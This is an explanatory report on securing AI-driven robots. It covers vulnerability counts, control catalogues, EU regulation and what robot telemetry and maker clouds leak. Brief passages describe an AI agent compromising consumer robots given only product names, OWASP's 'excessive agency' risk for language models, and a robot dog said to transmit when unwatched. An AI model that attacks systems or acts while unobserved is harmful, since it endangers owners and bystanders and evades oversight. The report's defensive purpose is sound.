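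The database includes only flaws that someone has found and published. Researchers can easily buy a cheap consumer robot and take it apart, so such models are probably overrepresented, while a hospital robot under a restrictive lease may never get the same attention. Modern Robotics & A.I. does not report how the group chose among the disclosed flaws or decided which ones were specific to robots.

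The group itself judged which flaws could affect safety, and it stresses that these are not proven attacks. The company VicOne, which helped to build the database, sells robot security and so benefits if buyers are worried. The researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the Robotic Hacking Village, according to the village's entry on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* nevertheless calls the community "vendor-neutral". The 81 deserves more caution than the 167 because outsiders can check whether a flaw needs a login much more easily than whether it could seriously hurt someone.

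None of these counts measures how often attacks happen. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026, when AI tools were finding many new ones, but this doesn't mean that attacks doubled. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered. That figure covers software of all kinds, and nobody has shown that it holds for robots. A count also gives a flaw in one laboratory prototype the same weight as a flaw in 68,000 toys.

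### How often people really attack robots

Researchers, not criminals, found the flaws in the toys and the Unitree humanoid. Their demonstrations show that an attack works under the tested conditions, which can be narrow. Olivier Laflamme, who took over the humanoid, says that one hacked robot could pass the attack to the next. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that he tested this on two robots in one room.

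Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that strangers had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities that May, driven them around and shouted abuse through their speakers. These attacks suggest that people will hijack robots when they can, but a robot vacuum can do little harm by running into someone. Surve and colleagues knew of no major attack on a humanoid as of 2025.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It includes none of the 34 flaws in *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a listing for the organisation behind ROS, although working attack code is public for 22 of them. It also includes none of the seven flaws in *mobile-industrial-robotics Vulnerabilities*, the corresponding page for the maker of the MiR robots. This is only weak evidence that attackers have mostly left these products alone.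 Somebody has to notice an attack before anyone can catalogue it, and many robots keep no record of the commands they receive.

Forecasts of exploitation have the same problem. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It is trained largely on attacks detected on ordinary IT networks, so its training data includes few attacks on robots, if any.

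Suppose 10,000 humanoids had each run for a year without a known attack. By a standard statistical rule, the yearly attack rate would be at most about 3 in 10,000 per robot, with 95% confidence. A site with 100 humanoids would then expect at most about one attack every 33 years. This estimate relies on every attack having been detected, attacks striking robots independently, and next year's attackers behaving like last year's. None of these assumptions is safe. For example, attacks may not be independent, because one flaw in a manufacturer's cloud can expose the whole fleet at once.

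Attackers' abilities are changing as well. IOActive (2026) argues that the specialist knowledge needed to attack robots no longer protects them. It cites tests in which an AI agent, given only each product's name and access to it, compromised consumer robots, including a window cleaner. IOActive sells security testing and one of its staff worked on the research, but the test results support its argument.

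For these reasons, the rule for the three robots takes into account how easy an attack is but not how often attacks occur. Where the worst credible injury is marginal or worse, a lack of recorded attacks shouldn't lower the priority, and staff should rate the path again whenever an attack becomes easier, for example because someone has published working code. For flaws that only expose data, ignoring frequency could make organisations overspend on attacks that may never come, so EPSS and CISA's catalogue are reasonable guides to what to patch first.

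## Choosing the standards and control catalogues to build on

No published standard covers every risk that an organisation may find when it rates a robot, from a leaked floor plan to a broken arm. Security catalogues deal mainly with data and intruders, while robot safety standards deal mainly with accidents. An organisation therefore does best to keep the catalogue its existing policy is based on and add clauses from machinery standards and laws. A new robot-only policy would discard the clauses on accounts, backups and stored data that already work.

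### How to extend a general catalogue

NIST's overlay for operational technology (OT) is a good model, because NIST gives its reason for each control that it adds to a baseline. The same procedure works with other catalogues:

1. Select a baseline. Under FIPS 199, a robot that could kill someone is a high-impact system. One that could cause a significant but not life-threatening injury is moderate, even if it stores nothing of value.
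2. Remove the controls that don't apply, such as spam protection on a robot that has no email.
3. Add the controls that the robot's risks call for.
4. Set the parameters, which are blanks that the catalogue leaves for the organisation to fill in, such as a time limit.
5. Record the reason for each change.

The table shows the difference this makes by tracing AC-17, the control for remote access, for a moderate-impact system. The last row is an example of what a robot's owner might write.

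| Version | What it requires | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| General baseline | Monitor remote sessions, encrypt them, route them through managed access points and restrict privileged commands | Standard selection |
| OT overlay | Also provide a way to cut off remote access, and authenticate remote commands | An unauthorised command could injure or kill someone |
| Robot overlay | Cut off remote access within ten seconds of the robot reaching its safe state. Authenticate every command that moves the robot, changes a limit or installs software | The robot carries loads among people, and a sudden disconnection could leave one in the air |

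The robot version adds no new controls. It only fills in the blanks in existing ones, but this takes most of the thought. NIST offers no OT guidance on authenticating remote commands, so the owner has to decide which commands to authenticate. NIST also treats removing a control with a blank as equivalent to setting the blank to "none". An auditor who sees AC-17 on the list needs to read the values too, because a control set to "none" requires nothing.

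When a robot can't support a control, NIST allows a compensating control, a substitute that gives equivalent or comparable protection. The organisation has to document why it couldn't use the original, how the substitute protects the system and who accepts the remaining risk. For example, if a device can't authenticate its wireless users, NIST suggests reducing the area that its signal covers. That may be adequate for a robot in a locked hall, but it achieves little in a shared corridor, where strangers walk within range.

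### What the general catalogues offer

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 organisational, people, physical and technological controls. An organisation compares its own risks with this list and may add controls from elsewhere, so a certified organisation can extend its policy to robots without changing framework. Annex A does not cover how equipment behaves physically, including whether it could harm people. Its "physical" controls, such as locks and secure cabling, protect equipment from people.

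The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 groups security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It is useful for reporting to a board, but too general to determine how to handle a robot. For example, one outcome is that incidents are contained, and a script that disconnects a robot halfway down an aisle would meet it even if doing so were unsafe.

NIST's full catalogue, SP 800-53, is by far the most detailed of the three, with more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. It is free, and an organisation with an ISO certificate can copy controls from it into its own list. But a site with one delivery robot has no use for most of it and would do better to start from the crosswalk at the end of this section.

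### What the operational-technology layer adds

The OT overlay is the closest to a ready-made extension, but *Operational Technology*, its entry in NIST's overlay repository, calls it a "partial tailoring" of the catalogue. NIST wrote it for all kinds of OT and suggests using it as the basis for more specific overlays. For a robot, it needs additions in at least two places.

The more serious gap is privacy: NIST left all controls that deal only with privacy out of the overlay, because their relevance varies by sector. The omission hardly matters for a pump, but a humanoid with several cameras needs those controls. A policy writer who replaces the general catalogue with the overlay, instead of using both, would drop them without noticing.

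The other gap is inside the robot, where the main computer often communicates with the joints over simple links such as serial connections. Many of the catalogue's network controls assume that devices have network addresses, and NIST warns that the controls generally need tailoring for links like these. For example, a rule that requires a firewall between network segments does not protect them.

The overlay is more helpful on suppliers. NIST suggests that an organisation may treat a system as external if it can't see enough of the system's controls to trust them, and gives vendor support as a common example. The maker's cloud usually fits this description. The owner then needs a documented business case for the connection and someone to accept the risk.

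IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial automation, has separate parts for the owner of a plant, the integrator who builds it and the makers of its components. Its main design idea is to divide a system into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. The box-carrying robot could have three zones:

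- The safety zone holds the laser scanners, the safety controller and the brakes.
- The motion zone holds the AI model and the computers that drive the joints.
- The connection zone holds the Wi-Fi, the Bluetooth, the tablet and the link to the maker's cloud.

Each conduit then gets its own rules. For example, the rules for the conduit from the motion zone to the safety zone might allow status messages but block changes to the safety program.

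IEC 62443-3-2, which covers risk assessment, requires safety-related assets to have their own zone. If the designer can't separate them from other assets, the whole zone counts as safety-related. The safety controller of the MiR-100 transport robot was reachable over Wi-Fi, so an assessor applying this rule would have had to require either a barrier between the two or Wi-Fi protection as strict as the safety controller's.

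The owner gives each zone a target security level, which describes the attacker that the zone should withstand:

- Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, such as a visitor tapping on the tablet.
- Level 2 covers a deliberate attack with simple means and general skills, such as a former employee with a downloaded tool.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems.
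- Level 4 covers the same kind of attack with extensive resources and strong motivation, as a state might have.

The series distinguishes the target level from the level a component is capable of and the level a site achieves. A robot capable of level 2 may achieve less if its new owner leaves Bluetooth open. The definitions also depend on the attacker's skill, and tests on consumer robots cited by IOActive show that AI agents can now supply some of that skill. An owner who chose level 2 because specialists were unlikely to attack should therefore reconsider.

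IEC 62443-3-3, the part on system requirements, already corrects two of the harmful clauses in ordinary IT policies. It requires that accounts people need for essential functions never lock, even temporarily. It also requires that a system be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation.

Security levels describe who might attack but don't cover injury, so an owner still needs a separate rating of what the robot could do to a person. Zones are also harder to define on a robot than in a plant. A mobile robot may change networks as it moves, and if one computer runs both the phone app and the motion control, there may be no boundary to enforce. The series deals with attacks, so it offers little protection when an authorised command leads a model to estimate a distance incorrectly.

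### What the robot safety standards require on security

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers the installations built around them. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only to the extent that an attack could affect safety. A maker has to consider whether tampering could defeat a protective measure, but a camera feed leak that causes no movement is outside the standard's purpose. The standard doesn't replace a security catalogue, but IEC 62443 can supply the controls. A buyer can reasonably ask for the pages of the risk assessment that deal with attacks.

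ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and devices that help people walk. The 2014 edition focuses on accidental hazards, including collisions and loss of stability, and has no comparable scheme for attacks. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly.

Humanoids fit neither standard well, because many safety measures ultimately cut power and a humanoid without power falls over. The draft ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright. It addresses stability rather than security, but it is relevant to security because an attacker who can trigger a stop can also make the robot fall. Until ISO publishes it, buyers can use the draft to prepare questions but can't demand a certificate of conformity.

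### Catalogues written for robots

China has a national standard for the information security of service robots, GB/T 45502-2025. VicOne's *From Perception to Action* explains that the standard, in effect since 1 October 2025, covers personal, household and public-service robots. It is recommended but not compulsory. It treats the robot, the device that operates it and the maker's backend as one system, and it includes test methods.

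The backend belongs in scope because an assessment of the robot alone would miss flaws like the one at Pudu Robotics, which makes delivery robots for restaurants and hospitals. In August 2025 a researcher disclosed that Pudu's management platform checked who its users were but reportedly not which robots they were allowed to control. Any logged-in attacker could have redirected someone else's deliveries. Pudu has since fixed the flaw.

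An annex to the standard describes five capability levels. Level 1 protects interfaces and sensitive data, and level 2 adds authentication, backups and the handling of known flaws. Level 3 covers trusted communication, including protection against replayed commands. Level 4 adds monitoring and input checks. Only level 5 adds protection against attacks that manipulate what the robot perceives, decides or does. A maker could therefore reach level 2 without any defence against manipulated camera input. VicOne, which sells products for this market, notes that the levels are informative and not certification grades, so a buyer should ask for test results instead of a level.

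These levels describe the protection a robot has, whereas the levels in IEC 62443 describe the attacker it should withstand. A contract that requires "level 3" therefore has to name the standard.

*Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens et al., 2018) gives auditors a way to inspect a robot. It divides the robot into physical, network, firmware and application layers, and gives an objective, a rationale and a method for each criterion. For example, to find out whether someone could open the robot unnoticed, the auditor identifies every removable panel, looks for switches or seals that reveal tampering, and confirms that any switch sends the operator a real-time alert. A seal is weaker evidence because it sends no alert, so a tampered robot can stay in use until the next inspection.

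Mayoral Vilches and colleagues also want the robot's internal network to be as secure as its external one, which is good advice for robots built on ROS 2. But their 2018 framework predates the vision-language-action models in many current robots. One of its methods is to send malformed messages to a port and see whether the robot's state changes. Staff should do this only with the robot fenced off, for the same reason they shouldn't scan it while people are nearby.

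The seven-layer model from Surve and colleagues is better suited to tracing how an attack spreads. The layers run from the physical body through sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making and applications to the social interface. Surve and colleagues sorted 39 attacks and 35 defences into these layers and built a matrix of attacks against defences. They found the social interface poorly defended. Researchers have documented attacks on it, such as inaudible voice commands, but few countermeasures that have been tested.

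Surve and colleagues then scored three humanoids, Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, at between 39.9% and 79.5%. They checked the scoring with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show that a score is stable, but not that a robot with a higher score is harder to attack. The team also argues that attacks cluster in seven layers because of how robots are built, not because researchers concentrate on those areas. The two explanations are hard to separate using the team's data, which come from published papers. The matrix is a good checklist, but the percentages are too uncertain to base a purchase on.

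SecuRoPS is a framework for deploying social robots securely and ethically in public places. Oruma and colleagues followed it for their receptionist robot. The framework is most useful for planning a deployment with the people who will meet the robot. It helps less with loads and moving arms, which their pilot barely tested.

*White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), from ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore, is a plan for future standards. It draws on a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives and names five gaps: data governance and privacy, AI safety and reliability, workplace safety, interoperability, and certification for buyers. It does not list security as a separate gap. It does note that badly handled data can affect safety as well as privacy, because robots act on it and learn from it, which privacy catalogues tend to miss.

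### Do the AI control lists cover physical action?

An organisation that already uses AI software may have adopted a list of AI controls, but two prominent lists barely cover robots. One of them, the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The domains include model security, data security and supply chains, but none is about physical movement.

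OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, comes closer. Its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which means a model can do undue damage because it has too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The list recommends removing whatever the model doesn't need and requiring human approval for consequential actions. The first remedy transfers well to robots, since one that only carries boxes doesn't need to be able to open doors. The second is more limited, because a person can approve a whole task but not hundreds of motor commands a second. Neither list sets limits on speed, force or stopping distance, so those have to come from machinery safety standards.

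### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union has the most developed legal requirements for robot security. They apply to products sold there, but buyers elsewhere can copy them into contracts. Their start dates changed recently, so older summaries are unreliable. The Singapore white paper, published in June 2026, gives August 2026 as the date for the AI Act to apply in full, but the EU changed that date a month later.

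| Date | What applies | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Makers |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Makers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses, such as some biometric identification and monitoring of workers | Makers and users |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | Makers, importers and distributors |
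| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | Makers |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has the most direct rules on physical harm from attacks. Under the heading "Protection against corruption", it requires that connecting another device, on site or remotely, does not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to report which safety software it is running and to collect evidence when anyone changes its software or configuration.

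Other clauses cover control systems, which must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks warrant it. A lost network connection must not make the machine drop what it is holding or prevent it from stopping. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Remote-controlled machines may respond only to signals from the intended control units.

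For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also provides for a remote supervisor where relevant. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or indirectly. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. In the containment example, a robot carried on down the aisle after a script had cut off its supervisor's tablet. Under this rule, a new robot with this function would have to stop without dropping its box.

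Makers will normally show compliance by following a harmonised standard, but the one on protection against corruption is late. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that EN 50742 was in its final vote. The draft's scope, as given in EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers hardware, software and data that could influence a machine's safety. A maker can either apply IEC 62443 or assign each safety function a level from 0, for fully isolated networks, to 3, for the most serious attack potential. The draft's worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, which are only partly comparable to a robot that walks among people.

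In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to delay the requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, arguing that they lacked clarity and harmonised standards. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* gives their cost estimate, more than €1 million for each platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that hazards from remote access were not new and that companies which had done nothing so far would not use the extra time. The complaint about late standards is fair, but IEC 62443 was already available to makers who wanted to start. In October 2026, IBF Solutions still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date, so buyers should plan for it.

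The regulation applies to machines that makers place on the market from that date, so it doesn't require owners to upgrade existing fleets. But an owner who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the maker's duties. A company should therefore get legal advice before replacing its robots' AI model with its own.

The **Cyber Resilience Act** covers most products with digital elements, including robots, although medical devices and some vehicles have their own rules. Makers must already send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they must also design products securely and handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. OT components often last two or three times as long, so a robot could spend much of its working life without updates. The act deals with cybersecurity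 and doesn't specify what a safe stop is.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. This takes AI in machinery out of the act's technical obligations, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. Until then, the existing machinery rules on self-evolving behaviour are the main ones for a robot's AI.

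The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. According to the recitals, the provider's intended purpose is decisive, and a system intended solely for automation or convenience doesn't fulfil a safety function. A model that detects people so that the robot stops would qualify, but one that only plans how to carry a box may not, even though its mistakes can also hurt someone. Buyers should ask how the maker has classified each model, and why.

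An employer that uses a robot as its maker intended has few direct duties under these product laws. Its obligations come mostly from workplace safety law, which requires it to provide equipment that staff can use safely, and from data protection law if the robot records people. Neither supplies a list of security controls, so the employer still needs its own.

### A crosswalk for extending the policy

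The table below matches ordinary policy clauses with the extensions a robot needs. Numbers in the first column refer to Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. In the third column, codes such as AC-17 come from NIST's catalogue, and "MR" marks points in Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation. The evidence comes from the robot or its records wherever possible, because a written rule doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

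| General control | Robot extension | Source clause | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory (5.9) | Command paths, safety functions and safety software versions | CM-8; MR 1.1.9 | One robot's entry, checked against the machine |
| Classification (5.12) | A separate rating for injury | RA-2, RA-3 | The rating of each harmful movement, with its date and author |
| Access restriction (8.3) | Limits on who can change speeds, maps and safety settings | AC-3 (11); MR 1.2.1 | A refused change from an ordinary account |
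| Network segregation (8.22) | A separate zone for safety functions | SC-7; IEC 62443-3-2 | A test showing that the office Wi-Fi can't reach the safety controller |
| Authentication (8.5) | A verified sender for every motion command | AC-17 (10); MR 3.3 | A log entry for a rejected command |
| Authentication (8.5) | A local stop that needs no password | AC-7; MR 1.2.4.3 | A demonstration with the operator's account locked |
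| Incident response (5.26) | Safe state before disconnection | AC-17 (9); MR 1.2.6 | The record of a drill with a loaded robot |
| Security during disruption (5.29) | A defined safe state for each task | CP-12, SI-17; MR 1.2.6 | Test results for lost power and lost network |
| Change management (8.32) | Safety tests after software and model updates | CM-4 (2); MR 1.2.1 | A test report for the version now installed |
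| Logging (8.15) | Commands, movements, stops and software changes | AU-2; MR 1.1.9 | A recent stop, reconstructed from the logs alone |
| Privacy (5.34) | Limits on what sensors record and send | PT family, absent from the OT overlay | Captured network traffic, compared with the maker's list of data |
| Supplier agreements (5.20) | Flaw notices, updates and an end-of-support date | AC-20, SR-8; Cyber Resilience Act | The signed contract and the latest flaw notice |
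| No close equivalent | Movement limits that the AI model can't override | MR 1.2.1 | A test in which the model proposes a forbidden movement |

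## Controlling what the robot's sensors record and send

An organisation has to know what data a robot creates before it can limit what the robot records and sends. Its document labels won't help much, because staff apply them when they write a document, and nobody labels the hours of video that a robot saves while carrying boxes to the stockroom.

Labelling data by file type doesn't work either, because the same camera records harmless images in a corridor and confidential ones in a laboratory. A simpler rule is to label all data from the robot's sensors according to the most sensitive room the robot may enter. This overprotects many hours of footage of empty corridors, but staff don't have to review the footage, which would itself be intrusive.

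### What a robot's data can reveal

Even robot data that looks purely technical, such as a log of joint positions and forces, can need a label. An arm works harder when it lifts a heavier box, so someone with a few months of the log could estimate how many boxes a site ships, how heavy they are and when the night shift takes its break. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, warns that long-term motion data can reveal working routines and the layout of a building.

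Robots may also produce behaviour logs and predictive models of the people they serve, as *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) points out. The survey *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a surgical model whose internal data encoded each surgeon's style and skill, which could be enough to identify the surgeon.

Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing. Tang, Barradas and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between a robot arm and its controller while the arm did one of four things: move an object, pour water, turn on a switch or press a key (*On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, 2023). Using 200 recordings, their software identified the action with 97% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

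The test favoured the attacker, who owned an identical arm and knew the target would perform only those four actions. For a remotely operated robot, *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) reports an average accuracy of only about 60%. The attacker also has to tap the connection, so most offices can treat this as a minor risk. The risk is greater in a hospital, where a sequence of movements could reveal a patient's treatment. Tang and colleagues tried making all packets the same size and sending them at a constant rate, but found it hard to hide the pattern without making the network less efficient.

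### What the Unitree G1 sends

The most detailed public evidence about a humanoid's telemetry comes from the Unitree G1. In September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of data inside one G1, just before the robot encrypted it. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) gives a shorter account of the same work.

The robot sent status reports of 4.5 to 4.6 KB every 300 seconds. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, the state of its joints, a list of running services, and processor and memory use. Neither account lists sound or images among the captured contents.

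Both accounts also give speeds of 1.03 and 0.39 Mbit/s for the robot's two telemetry connections. The higher speed would be enough for compressed video. But the longer account also gives the number of bytes sent, and the two sets of figures are far apart:

| Figure | Average rate |
|---|---|
| One 4.6 KB report every 300 seconds | 0.12 kbit/s |
| Main connection: 187,378 bytes in ten minutes | 2.5 kbit/s |
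| Second connection: 27,301 bytes in ten minutes | 0.36 kbit/s |
| Main connection: quoted speed | 1,030 kbit/s |
| Second connection: quoted speed | 390 kbit/s |

The byte totals are a better guide than the reported speeds to how much data the robot sent. At a steady 1.03 Mbit/s, the main connection would have carried about 77 MB in ten minutes, roughly 400 times the recorded total. Mayoral-Vilches calls the speeds "delivery rates", Linux's term for how fast a connection recently delivered data, so they may describe short bursts.

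If those totals are right, the robot wasn't streaming continuous video over these two connections during the recording. It probably wasn't streaming continuous speech either, since ordinary speech compression needs about 6 kbit/s or more. Smaller leaks remain possible. Two or three status reports account for at most 14 KB of the 187 KB, and the rest could be connection overhead, other messages or even a few photographs. The totals also leave out a third connection, which the robot used for its chat function.

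The claim that the robot conducts audio and video surveillance is inferred from its capabilities. Mayoral-Vilches found software for streaming video to the cloud and more than 40 internal data streams, including sound, video, lidar scans and 3D maps. According to the shorter paper, these channels could be used to spy on the robot's surroundings, but its "limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". The abstract of the longer report lists audio and visual data among the things the robot transmits, without that caveat.

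Later accounts vary in the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) says the telemetry "could potentially include" audio and visual data. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reports an allegation that the G1 regularly transmitted both, and adds that no independent audit of the whole platform has settled the matter.

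Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and connect only after the customer sets this up, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company said a connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. It also said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

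Much of the data the researchers captured can fairly be called "health status." The dispute is mainly about consent and where the data is sent. Mayoral-Vilches found no way to opt out and traced the servers to China. Unitree's privacy policy for its robot dogs also lists cases in which the company collects personal information without permission, including for national security.

Few later measurements are available. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, reports that the YouTuber Benn Jordan found suspicious traffic from a Unitree robot dog to Chinese servers whenever its software detected nobody watching. The article doesn't give the traffic's volume or contents, so it doesn't establish what the dog sent, but it is a good reason to test robots when they appear idle. In July 2026 the US banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds, according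 to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Owners of existing robots still have to find out for themselves what those robots send.

### Leaks that need little data, and leaks from the maker's cloud

Even a small amount of traffic can be sensitive. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* that the Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower, sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption, though its packets averaged only 67 bytes. That location is usually the owner's home.

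All the mowers shared one login to the maker's message server, which still had a default administrator password. This let the researchers list 267 connected robots and access the whole fleet's telemetry. An outside computer had already been connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 MB. The study doesn't establish whether it belonged to an intruder or someone working for the maker.

The mower the researchers examined held more than 8.4 GB of data, including 456 MB of 3D maps of the property and photographs taken when it had trouble navigating. The maps' presence in storage doesn't prove that the mower uploaded them, but it could have done so without the owner noticing, because a built-in cellular modem connected it to the internet without using the home network. The researchers found no documented way to turn off the modem, and no way to opt out of data collection.

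The flaw in Energize Lab's toy robots was in the company's cloud. TechSpot reports that the researcher who could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots could also see more than 31,000 children's profiles. The company's service had analysed the conversations and added conclusions. It described one woman as isolated and distrustful of her family, the kind of detail a fraudster would look for. A reporter tested the flaw by talking to a new robot for ten minutes. The robot said, "Your secrets are safe with me," but the researcher had the full transcript within minutes.

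Sammy Azdoufal, the researcher in that case, had earlier found a similar problem at DJI while trying to steer his own robot vacuum with a game controller. The company's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have opened their cameras and microphones and compiled floor plans of the homes, according to Fortune (2026). DJI has reportedly fixed the flaw (Semafor, *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers*, 2026).

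No firewall in the owner's building would have prevented the leaks at Energize Lab and DJI, because the robots were supposed to contact those companies' servers. An owner can limit such a leak only by sending the maker less data.

### Sending less, and only where it should go

The first step is a **data-flow inventory**, which lists what each sensor records, where the robot stores it, who receives it and when they delete it. The maker should supply a first version. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers the company's four-legged robot, is a useful model for what to request. It separates the metrics Spot sends automatically, such as distance walked and number of falls, from service logs, which may contain images and audio. The automatic metrics exclude images, audio and detailed 3D scans.

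The notice also shows why a buyer should ask which data they can inspect and which they can keep from being sent. Owners can inspect the metrics but not the service logs, although they decide whether to send the logs. Enterprise customers can switch the metrics off, but owners of the Explorer version can't. An inventory of data flows takes perhaps a few days of staff time, and somebody has to revise it whenever an update adds one.

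**Processing on the robot** reduces the amount of data it has to send. If software on board detects a person, the robot can send "person, two metres ahead" instead of a picture of them. This needs more computing power and drains the battery faster, and a model small enough to run on board may be less accurate. The maker also gets less data for diagnosing faults. CIIRC suggests running the speech and vision models on a nearby computer inside the robot's own protected network. This reduces the load on the robot, but the organisation has to buy and secure another machine.

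Researchers have also built systems that blur private details before an image leaves the robot, and proposed sensors that never form a recognisable image. The survey of foundation-model robots describes such privacy defences as fragmented, so a buyer shouldn't expect them in a standard product.

The next control is a firewall that lets the robot contact **only allowed destinations**. A list of forbidden addresses is weaker because the maker can move its servers at any time. The firewall has to be outside the robot because the owner may be unable to stop or redirect telemetry on the robot itself. On the G1, for example, a supervising program restarts any telemetry service that the owner stops, and encrypted settings prevent the owner from changing where the data goes.

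Someone has to maintain the firewall's address list, and blocking an address can disable updates or voice features. If part of the AI model runs in the cloud, a blocked connection may stop the robot mid-task, so staff should first test the firewall with the robot unloaded and nobody nearby. For highly sensitive sites, Mayoral-Vilches considers complete isolation the only guarantee against leaks, but an isolated robot loses many of its functions.

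**Cellular links** need separate controls because their traffic bypasses the company's firewall. The simplest option is to buy a robot without a cellular modem. Otherwise, the contract can require the maker to disable the modem, or the company can supply a SIM card whose traffic passes through its own network. Without a cellular link, an outdoor robot may lose theft tracking and remote support when it leaves Wi-Fi range.

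Phones and tablets can carry data out in the same way. The window cleaner in the Hookii study has no internet connection and reaches the maker's cloud through the owner's phone. Spot doesn't need internet access, but Boston Dynamics requires owners to periodically connect Spot's tablet to the robot and then to the internet, where the tablet passes on diagnostic data. The inventory and the firewall should therefore cover these devices too.

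### Protecting bystanders and stored data

A robot can film people without giving them any sign of it. In Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, a security laboratory describes how an attacker could have driven a small home robot around and recorded video without the family noticing. Mayoral-Vilches found no light or sound on the G1 to indicate recording. A light controlled by software offers limited reassurance, because an intruder who takes over the robot may be able to turn the light off. Researchers have already taken over the G1 over Bluetooth.

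**Physical shutters and microphone switches** avoid this problem if they block the lens or cut the microphone's power. But a robot can't navigate by a covered camera, and it may use the same camera to detect people. While the robot can move, nobody should cover a sensor that a safety function uses. A shutter is therefore best for a parked robot, or for a camera that the robot doesn't need for walking. Switching off the microphone is easier, because staff can send requests from a tablet instead.

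**Notice to bystanders** matters because visitors and cleaners never agreed to the maker's terms. Signs on the robot and at the entrance should state what it records, who receives the data and whom to ask about deletion, as well as anything data protection law requires. Signs cost little, but they offer weak protection because an employee who has to use the corridor can't really refuse to be recorded. The organisation should therefore also keep the robot out of places such as medical rooms and break rooms, even though this lengthens its routes.

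Maps need their own **retention limit**. A robot normally needs only the current map, and restoring an old one from a backup is hazardous. The policy could require deleting replaced maps after 30 days and navigation photographs after seven, unless they are needed for an incident investigation. Records of commands, movements and safety stops should be kept longer, because short limits make it harder to diagnose a fault that appears only once every few months. The maker's copies need a limit too. Boston Dynamics deletes service logs six months after upload if it no longer needs them, but sets no fixed period for its metrics.

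**Erasure** has to happen before resale or off-site repair because everything in the robot's storage leaves the building with it. The Hookii mower, for example, stored its owner's Wi-Fi password as readable text. Repair is harder because the technician may need the logs. The owner can export the fault records, check them for images, and erase the maps and passwords before shipping. If the robot is too broken to start, the owner may have to remove its storage or rely on a contract with the repairer. After erasure, staff have to map the building again and repeat the safety checks, which could take a day or more for a large site.

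### An acceptance test for the robot's traffic

The maker's inventory is only a description, so the buyer should check it before the robot enters any sensitive room. CIIRC recommends recording network traffic from the first start as part of acceptance. The buyer should make the recording on a router they control and include the time, destination, direction and size of every transfer. The recording must also cover the tablet and phone. For a cellular modem, the buyer needs usage records from the SIM provider or proof that the modem is off.

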